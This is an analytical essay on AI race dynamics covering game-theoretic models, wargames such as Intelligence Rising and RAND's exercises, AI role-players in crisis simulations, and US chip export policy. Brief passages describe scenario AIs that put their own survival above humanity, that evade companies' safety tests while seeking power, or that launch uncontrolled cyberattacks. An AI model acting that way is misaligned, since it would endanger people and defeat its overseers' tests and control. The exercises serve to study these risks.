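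They also consider what happens if rivals can see only the models a company has released. A company can then build up a secret lead before anyone responds. Longer delays make secret racing more attractive, and at intermediate levels of risk they can make pacing impossible. This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from *Racing to the Precipice* because the two concern different information. In the older model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their precautions once, whereas in the newer one, companies learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Knowing that the other side has slowed down may therefore help a treaty, even if it is harmful for both sides to know that they are almost level.

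### A rational state and an unreliable rival

A trust dilemma with less favorable payoffs shows how much a rational state might demand of its rival. Each pair lists State A's payoff first, then State B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that B shows restraint. A expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. If B shows restraint 60% of the time, A expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. A therefore races, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and B usually cooperates. A would race even if B were a government that wanted a treaty but gave in to its own military 40% of the time.

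The change from 1/9 to 2/3 comes entirely from the payoffs, so the term "trust dilemma" is little help in working out how good verification has to be. That requires estimating how much worse it is to restrain alone than to be in a mutual race.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that if states could show each other they were reliably rational, this would be enough to establish trust in an agreement. It would not be enough in a game where both choose once, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and two rational states that expect each other to race will both race.

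The states are better off if they can watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can each stop permanently. If a company sees at once when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, neither goes past a certain level of technology. At that level, each company knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and find it best to stop too. The result requires both good monitoring and confidence that the other side is rational.

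They then suppose that each company suspects the other of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. As trust rises further, two rational companies become less likely to race forever.

Better monitoring doesn't always help companies stop. In one of their examples, each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. That is enough trust for both to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each company would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is below about 0.6, a company is willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow quickly. The required level of trust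 is so low because the example assumes a very high risk of disaster, and it is not an estimate for real companies.

The chief executives have described their position in much the same terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a trust dilemma, although an executive risks very little by expressing them at a conference.

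### Players who make mistakes

The crazy type errs in only one direction, towards racing. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced a way of modelling players who can err in either direction. These players usually choose the better option, but not always, and they are more likely to get it wrong when the options are close in value. Each also takes the other's mistakes into account. In the usual version, with two options, the chance of restraint is

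P(restrain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U_restrain − U_race)))

where U is the expected payoff from each option and λ measures how reliably the player picks the better one. At λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As λ increases, the player comes closer to always choosing the better option.

In the trust game above, restraint is worth 4*p* − (2 + *p*), or 3*p* − 2, more than racing. If both states have the same λ and behave alike, *p* has to satisfy

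p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3p − 2)))

With λ = 5, the states can still sustain mutual restraint. If each expects the other to show restraint 99% of the time, restraint has an expected payoff 0.97 higher than racing, and the formula again gives about a 99% chance that each will show restraint.

With λ = 1, mutual restraint breaks down. If both states start out expecting 99% restraint, the advantage of restraint is still 0.97, but these less reliable players restrain only about 73% of the time. When each takes this into account, restraint falls to 54%, then 41%, and eventually settles at about 20%, the only symmetric solution at λ = 1. The states' aims have not changed, and both still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

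Error makes restraint more common in a prisoner's dilemma where racing always yields 1 more than restraint. For example, each state might get 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. Perfectly rational states always race, but at λ = 1 each state restrains itself with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

| λ | Restraint in the trust game | Restraint in the prisoner's dilemma |
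|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 99% or almost 0% | 0.7% |
| No error | 100% or 0% | 0% |

(At λ = 5 and with no error, the trust game also has an unstable solution in between, at about 73% and 67% respectively.)

Error therefore leads to more racing between states that expect each other to hold back, and to less between states that expect each other to race. A forecaster who decides that leaders are less rational than a scenario assumes also needs to know which game the leaders are playing and what each expects of the other before predicting more racing or less.

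In the trust game column, if two states start from random choice and slowly become more reliable, restraint falls from 50% to 20%, then to 2%, and then almost to zero. A solution with high restraint appears only when λ reaches about 3.1, and becoming more reliable would not move the states to it, because they would already have to expect restraint from each other. If two states that do show restraint gradually become less reliable, the rate at which each restrains falls to about 88%. With slightly more error, it then falls abruptly to less than 1%.

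If each state in the prisoner's dilemma independently restrains 27% of the time, both restrain only about 7% of the time, so mistakes rarely produce a joint pause. In about 39% of cases, one state restrains while the other races, which could be the most dangerous outcome if the lone racer gains a decisive lead.

The damage from a mistake also depends on the response to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. That works if neither company ever makes a mistake, but a single rogue project would end the arrangement for good. The paper also describes a more forgiving equilibrium, in which a company that has moved slightly ahead can wait for its rival to catch up, and both then return to pacing.

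### How far the error model can be trusted

Nobody has measured λ for a government, and its value can't be interpreted without the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that multiplying all the payoffs by some factor divides the estimated λ by the same factor. Calling λ = 5 "rational" and λ = 1 "irrational" in general would therefore be a mistake. The formula also implies that players with a fixed λ make fewer mistakes when the stakes rise. That may be true of a company setting a price, but it is less obviously true of a sleep-deprived leader in a crisis.

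Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this form. The version with a single λ can't fit every pattern. It can never predict more than 50% restraint in the prisoner's dilemma above, because restraint is the worse option and the model never makes the worse option more likely than the better one.

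Experiments suggest that quantal response models, which allow for error, predict human behaviour better than models with perfect rationality (*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, 2026). The same paper introduces a version with correlated choices, which fits data from twelve games between people much better than the standard one. Two governments reacting to the same alarming news might well make correlated mistakes too, which the calculation above ignores.

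Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a game much closer to an AI race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

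Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. The participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead.

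The participants reacted to each other more than to the size of the danger, which gives some reason to doubt that states will pause once they see how bad a catastrophe would be. But the findings about rivals and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed, so they need repeating. The participants were also individuals risking a private setback, whereas a government would risk a disaster for everyone and have time to take advice.

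Some of that advice may come from AI. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on high-stakes scenarios with the structure of well-known games. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of trust dilemmas (also called stag hunts). In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action 98% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

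Random error can't explain a figure of 98%, because the formula allows at most 50%. The model's choices seem to have served a different aim, such as the good of both sides. Similarly, a government that keeps choosing the option a modeller thinks is worse may not be making mistakes, because the modeller may have misjudged the government's payoffs. For example, a modeller could be wrong about whether China is racing for superintelligence.

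### Rational states that still fight

In all of these games, the players can only race or hold back. Real states can also bargain or attack each other, so the obstacles to a settlement that Fearon identified in *Rationalist explanations for war* also matter. These are private information and the inability to commit to a deal.

Private information can cause a war even if nobody miscalculates. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. B has either a 20% or a 50% chance of winning a war, and only B knows which. If its chance is 20%, war is worth 10 to B, so it will accept any offer of at least 10. If its chance is 50%, war is worth 40, so it will accept nothing less than 40.

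State A can offer 40, avoid war for certain and keep 60. It can also offer 10. A then keeps 90 if B is weak, but if B is strong there is a war, which is worth 40 to A. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak. The low offer is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70, on average, so A makes it and accepts a 40% chance of war. B can't remove this risk by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get another 30.

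In an AI race, the hidden fact might be how good a country's unreleased models are, or how well it could protect its data centres from sabotage. A government that is behind has reason to exaggerate its progress to get better terms, while one that is ahead may prefer to hide its lead in case its rival attacks before the gap grows. Inspections could help, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check than most, because superintelligence now seems to require very large data centres, which are hard to hide and can be kept apart from military systems. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites.

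Even perfect inspections wouldn't remove the commitment problem. They can show that a rival is keeping its promise today, but not that it will still want to after gaining a decisive advantage. This affects any US–China agreement, including Plan A in *AI 2040*. If a country is falling behind, as Weakville was in the earlier example, a calm and well-informed leader might therefore have a stronger reason to attack than one who hadn't noticed.

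## What people do when they play the parts in tabletop exercises

A race model needs numbers for how much each government values winning and how much it fears a catastrophe, and nobody has measured either. A tabletop exercise avoids the need for these numbers by having people play the parts and make the decisions. Each turn, a moderator describes the situation, the players say what they will do, and the moderator tells them the result and moves the clock forward.

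Exercises also differ in how they set the pace of AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI improves by default at the pace described in *AI 2027*. RAND writes the AI's abilities into a script. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge have developed since 2018, the teams advance AI by spending on research.

Forecasters use exercises partly because a formal model can contain only the moves its author thought of. A player might bribe a rival's engineers, for example, when a modeller had allowed only for racing and holding back. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) recommends gaming for policy problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. But a game's assumptions about behaviour are harder to find than a model's. Armstrong and colleagues put theirs into a few lines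 of algebra, while a game's are spread across the rules, the moderator's rulings and the players' own ideas about how governments behave.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Most games had eight to twelve players, usually in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

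Each turn covers two years. The teams choose their actions without seeing each other's choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. In each turn, a team can take two policy actions of any kind, and it divides its AI research among different projects. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, military and cyber power, and rolls dice when a result is uncertain.

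The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll determines whether a team's AI is safe. Several teams often deploy such an AI on the final turn, and each rolls separately, so a single failure is enough to make the game end badly. If each AI had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 49% with two AIs and 34% with three.

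The government players were slow and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Governments that acted firmly on AI safety early in a game sometimes lost interest later. The score for global stability typically began at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

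Elections often disrupted the American team's strategy. Before a presidential election, the team sometimes used its actions only to help its own party win. When a Republican succeeded a Democrat, other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements, and these games tended to end badly. The Chinese team behaved more consistently and put more effort into safety. The Chinese company's players spent most of their time at the government's table planning joint moves, although nobody had told them to.

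Most teams deceived each other. A company might sign a treaty against advancing the most capable AI and then keep advancing it in secret. American companies acted in secret from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves in all the games.

Teams rarely cooperated unless a government imposed it, by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder for teams that had agreed to thorough inspections. The games that went best tended to involve years of trust-building, followed by a treaty with strong verification.

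In quite a few games, the side about to lose the race attacked the leading side to stop it. This is closer to what Fearon's commitment problem would predict than China's inaction in the race ending of *AI 2027* is. The attacks made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about war over AI than they had been before the games. They came to think that an agreement protecting each side's autonomy, no matter which side won the race, was critical.

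In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly gave teams the option to delay deployment. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many players already knew about the dangers of AI and had often spent the game warning governments about them.

### How much of this came from the rules

Some of these results were partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A government limited to two policy actions every two years is also bound to look slow. The games can show what might happen if governments are that limited, but they are weak evidence that real governments are.

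The contrast between Washington and Beijing has a similar problem, because the rules gave China more unity and more stable aims before anyone had made a choice. Every second turn, the facilitator rolled dice to decide the American election, taking account of factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. China had no equivalent roll for a succession struggle. Nationalising a company was also easier for China, since an American team had to pass an extra check for opposition in Congress or the courts.

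The players' own ideas also affected how they played their roles. The facilitators found that even Americans were not good at switching between presidents of different parties, and that portrayals of Republican presidents varied a great deal. They took this variation as a sign of how uncertain such a presidency would be, but it could equally mean that the players didn't know many Republicans. None of the games with a fixed location took place in China, and the players, who were mostly American and European, were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

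The rules did not require anyone to lie, break a treaty or attack the leader, so those results are better evidence of how people respond to a race. But players know roughly when a game will end, and cheating on the last turn can't be punished later. The random ending in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment reduced this problem. In Intelligence Rising, the treaties mostly failed near the end, which is when a player who cared only about the score would break them.

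The evidence also depends heavily on memory, and the paper's statements that something "usually" happened are not based on a count. Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, the three main facilitators each listed what they had learned, with help from their old forms, and then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth author. All three had helped design the game and regularly exchanged lessons while running it.

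The refusal to delay deployment is clearer because it has no exceptions. If players faced that choice in 40 independent games and never delayed, the chance of a delay would probably be below about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But that estimate would apply only to similar players in the same game, where deploying the AI can win and delaying it can look like giving up. A chief executive with shareholders, a family and a legal department might or might not be more cautious.

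### Advising a president who isn't in the room

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the heads of American departments and agencies at a National Security Council meeting that has to advise the President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and it usually gets worse in the second of the two turns.

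In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected an AI acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Because they could hardly do both, some players looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that the attackers were AIs that no one controlled.

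The two responses are nearly opposite, and they follow from different beliefs about a single fact. If a scenario writer assumes that officials will know within days who attacked them, the scenario may move towards cooperation when a real government that guessed wrongly would be preparing for war.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario closer to *AI 2027*. American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. In the second turn, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

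All the players in a run received the same briefing but disagreed about what to do. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. As with the Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027*, the outcome depended on who took part, even if everyone was rational.

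Across the four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, while in another everyone had worked in government.

RAND asked for only light role-play. Players represented their department's interests and did not have to imitate anyone who had held the job. That makes sense for finding gaps in the government's preparations, but it leaves out the individual personalities that Kahn thought a scenario should make analysts consider. The President also never speaks, so he can't reject good advice. Since nobody plays China, the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to the recommendations.

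Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of exercises, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By the time of the first report, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. A later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Here too, the recommendations depended on judgements that the briefing could not settle, such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it.

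### Playing the world of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises in writing *AI 2027* and also runs them for outsiders. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session with a dozen people. One played the American President, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

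Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The resulting AI would put its own survival above the good of humanity if forced to choose. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would have been. An exercise can therefore understate what such an AI would do to the people around it, unless the moderator compensates by ruling that its plans succeed.

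The project has also run versions in which one government is much more competent, and much more afraid of losing control of AI, than the organisers expect. This tests the rational-actor assumption fairly directly, because everyone else is supposed to behave as usual.

One player took part in two tabletop exercises. In the first, which resembled Plan A from *AI 2040*, the American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and frightened government and refused to accept either human extinction or American dominance. The AIs won that game easily.

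The player said that China had much less to bargain with. If talks failed in the first game, the United States could go back to winning the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China would take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China had less computing power and little to offer an America that didn't care about the risk. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly, although the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

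On this account, a more rational government changes the ending only if it is also strong enough to impose its preferences. But each result comes from one game, and the dice may have given the two AIs different goals. The AI in "Optimal China" was strongly power-seeking, and the companies' safety tests missed this. The humans might have lost to that AI in the American version too.

Separating the effect of competence from luck would take many more games. If the true chance of a good ending were 80% in one version and 40% in the other, the project would need roughly 23 games of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adler's session lasted five hours, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to war game AI superintelligence scenarios* (2025). At that length, 46 games with 12 players each would take 2,760 person-hours, about twice as many as RAND's first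 52 exercises took.

### Who sits at the table

Players don't face the political pressures that presidents face, and running more games would not change that. A player who signs an unpopular treaty has no voters, donors or career to lose. In Intelligence Rising, a team that loses the White House plays the next president. Two or three players can also agree on a policy in minutes, without an interagency process or a hostile committee in Congress. This probably makes governments in exercises more united than real ones. It also leaves little room for non-strategic behaviour, meaning actions that nobody chose for their effect on rivals, such as following routine or rewarding a loyal supporter.

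The lack of real consequences can also make players more reckless. In a few games of Intelligence Rising, players used nuclear weapons. These games are not evidence that leaders would do the same.

People who already worry about AI are overrepresented among the players. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk very seriously. Kokotajlo is a friend and former colleague of Adler's. The players' knowledge of the subject helps, but they may recognise the danger sooner than a real cabinet would. This probably makes the games too cautious, so a result is harder to dismiss when such players still race than when they negotiate a pause.

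The moderator also has a large influence. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators sometimes differed in how they handled the nationalisation of a company or judged whether an AI was safe. A participant in one of the AI Futures Project's games complained that the response to a creative plan depended on what the game master could work out quickly. If the moderator believes treaties fail, a treaty in the game may well fail, and the players will remember that it did.

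Intelligence Rising has been tested against real events once, informally. Its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to make an impression on players, and by 2024 they thought this faster pace had been more accurate than the pace they had expected. But they had left start-ups such as OpenAI out of the main story, and start-ups went on to lead much of the field.

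### When an AI takes a seat

Replacing the people with AIs is appealing because an AI can play the same game hundreds of times. The American military tried an earlier version of this with computer models, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that play became more "rational" and also involved more use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advise an American president in a game about a crisis with China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models that are now long out of date, simulate whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but GPT-4 matched the humans on only eight.

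The models resembled human players less in their simulated discussions than in their choices. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the researchers told the models that the advisers had to argue. Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. The discussions contained almost none of the bargaining among officials that Allison described.

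In *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), researchers at George Mason University's National Security Institute gave the same kind of crisis to a human and an AI version of the National Security Council. The humans tried to raise the stakes and changed their priorities as the game went on, while the AI played defensively and kept essentially the same priorities throughout. The models in Lamparth's study had been more likely than people to escalate on the first move, so AI players are not reliably more peaceful or more warlike than people.

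*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise the same institute ran in November 2025, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI kept up the pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned some oil exports and released staged video of the incident. Its response split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who wanted restraint.

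The NATO players and four outside experts on Russia found much of this realistic but thought the AI was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, took a disproportionate step or used the personal pressure between leaders that they associated with Vladimir Putin. It also carried out its plans without the corruption, supply problems and false reports that hamper the real Russian state. An AI like this would almost automatically give a forecaster three of the four conditions: unity, stable aims and a steady search for the best response.

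Some of that rationality came from the instructions, which required the AI to produce one unified decision each turn, penalised it for risking escalation, and didn't describe Putin's temperament. ChatGPT 4.0 was also an old model even then, so newer ones might do better. Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that would make him take greater risks. That might produce a more lifelike Putin, but the profile's writer would have to decide how volatile he is, and running the game a thousand times would not show whether that judgment was right.

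In *Red Kraken*, the Washington think tank CSIS concluded with more confidence that a trained AI agent could mimic Beijing effectively. In July 2026 it had members of the House of Representatives defend American transport networks against an agent playing Beijing during a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. Both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, then moved to whatever the Americans had left exposed.

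The agent had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, so its attacks unsurprisingly resembled earlier ones. Finding the least defended target also has a fairly clear best answer and doesn't require modeling arguments within the Chinese leadership. An agent that always finds the weakest point is useful for testing port security. But a forecaster who let it play the Chinese government through several years of an AI race would be assuming that factions, failed orders and changes of leader never interfered with the government's plans.

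## How the United States government has acted on AI

In 2025 and 2026, American officials feuded over AI, issued orders that nobody carried out and reversed course several times. This does not prove that the government acts irrationally, because a reversal can come from new information, from the way an agency works or from one official outmanoeuvring another. Allison built his three models of government action to distinguish these causes.

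### One chooser, routines or bargaining

The rational-policy model treats a nation as a single decision-maker with one set of goals. An analyst using it starts from an action the nation took and looks for a goal that would make the action sensible. Allison describes how two RAND analysts, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, checked each possible Soviet goal in sending missiles to Cuba against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that the Soviet Union was only probing American intentions, because it was also installing longer-range missiles that were more expensive and easier to see.

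In the organisational model, a government's actions are the output of large agencies following standard procedures, so an agency's recent behaviour is the best predictor of what it will do next. Leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" such agencies. In the bargaining model, officials with different goals and unequal power compete to shape decisions, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

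Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game that someone watches on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The viewer will assume that each side has one player. But suppose a black rook makes a move that helps to lose a black knight and brings black no benefit, but makes the rook the main guardian of the palace. After a few games like that, the viewer might suspect that several people control the black pieces and that the one with the rook is acting in his own interest.

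Bendor and Hammond sort such models by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether they share goals, whether they are fully rational and whether they are fully informed. By these criteria, Allison's organisational and bargaining models overlap, since both can describe many imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals. The criteria cover unity, accurate beliefs and best response, but not whether goals change over time. Bernstein wrote in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book left some conceptual problems unsolved. Any explanation drawn from the models therefore needs its own evidence.

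Allison chose the missile crisis partly because a small group was making decisions under a threat to the whole nation, which should have suited the rational model. Most AI policy in 2025 and 2026 was ordinary government business. Officials who believed that superintelligence was months away might act with more unity than officials have shown so far.

### Selling chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to stay within the limits of 2023, and the H200 is an older but much more powerful chip. The main decisions of the second Trump administration were these:

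| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of President Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed, with a 25% tariff | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too | Tighter |
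| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

That is six decisions in 20 months but only two changes of direction, which is steadier than the headlines suggested at the time.

The best strategic explanation is that Washington wants China to depend on American chips that are good but not the best. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made this case to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he largely convinced them that selling China less powerful chips would discourage it from developing its own. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump approved H200 exports to China after concluding that the Chinese company Huawei already offered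 systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market and overwhelming Huawei.

This is roughly how a rational actor would deliberate. It also explains the later tightening, because a policy of selling China second-best chips fails if Chinese companies can rent the best ones in Malaysia.

The government also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with Beijing, according to The Wire China (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that when the government took its 15% cut, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why it should not expand to other industries. More than 20 former national security officials and five Senate Democrats had already urged the Commerce Department to reverse the H20 approval, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call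 on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). But it may be rational for a government to give up some of its technological lead if it also values revenue and a trade truce. The President in *AI 2027* never considers this exchange because he wants only to stay ahead.

The H20 ban is the hardest fact to fit with the strategic explanation. Banning the weaker chip in April 2025 worked against keeping China dependent, while approving the stronger chip in December worked against holding China back. The government may have changed its view of Huawei between the two decisions, which could reconcile them, but the only evidence for this is one anonymous source. The ban could also have been meant as a concession to offer later in the trade dispute. That would explain the H20's return in July, but so would lobbying by Nvidia. Newsday reports that the company took a $4.5 billion hit in one quarter and expected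 to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next, which gave Huang a strong reason to lobby.

Policy was also inconsistent in the weeks before the ban. In early April 2025 NPR reported that the administration had backed away from restricting the H20. The version on OPB (2025) gives a partly organisational explanation for earlier delays, a shortage of staff at the Bureau. WBHM's headline for the same story, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, suggests a personal explanation. The administration still halted sales that month. By then Chinese technology companies, expecting controls, had bought $16 billion worth of H20s in three months. A late and widely expected control can leave the rival with a larger stockpile than it would otherwise have built.

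### Three approvals and no rule

The bargaining explanation is strongest for 2026. Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six people who attended the discussions or were briefed on them, report that in May, in August and on 5 November Trump approved action against the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick and his undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Trump called Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. Musk sided with Bessent and the secretaries of State and Defense, while Lutnick warned of a trade war. Trump said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but nothing had happened six days later.

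All six sources are anonymous, and they seem to come largely from the side that wanted the controls. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at an earlier meeting that day. Other evidence of the split is on the record. Bessent complained on television that four departments and offices had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting chips to China. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) quotes him as saying that Commerce "has the pen". The rule on rented chips appeared three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council,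 which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule.

The organisational model suggests a more mundane explanation, that an agency might well wait while prosecutors work. In a joint statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Justice had then taken the lead in a criminal probe. However, another *Scoop* by Curi and Caputo (2026) cites a New York Times report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened.

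A staff shortage doesn't explain the delay either, because it would have slowed licences as well as restrictions. The bureau was quick with licences, and according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The delay in restrictions looks more like the result of a preference among the bureau's leaders.

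The delay may have been the President's own strategy. Trump suggested afterwards that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." A president who wants both a trade truce and a crackdown may find it convenient to order the crackdown while a cabinet member stalls it. One official also told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously changed Trump's mind in private. If so, the delay reflected a conflict between the President's own aims more than a lack of unity in his government.

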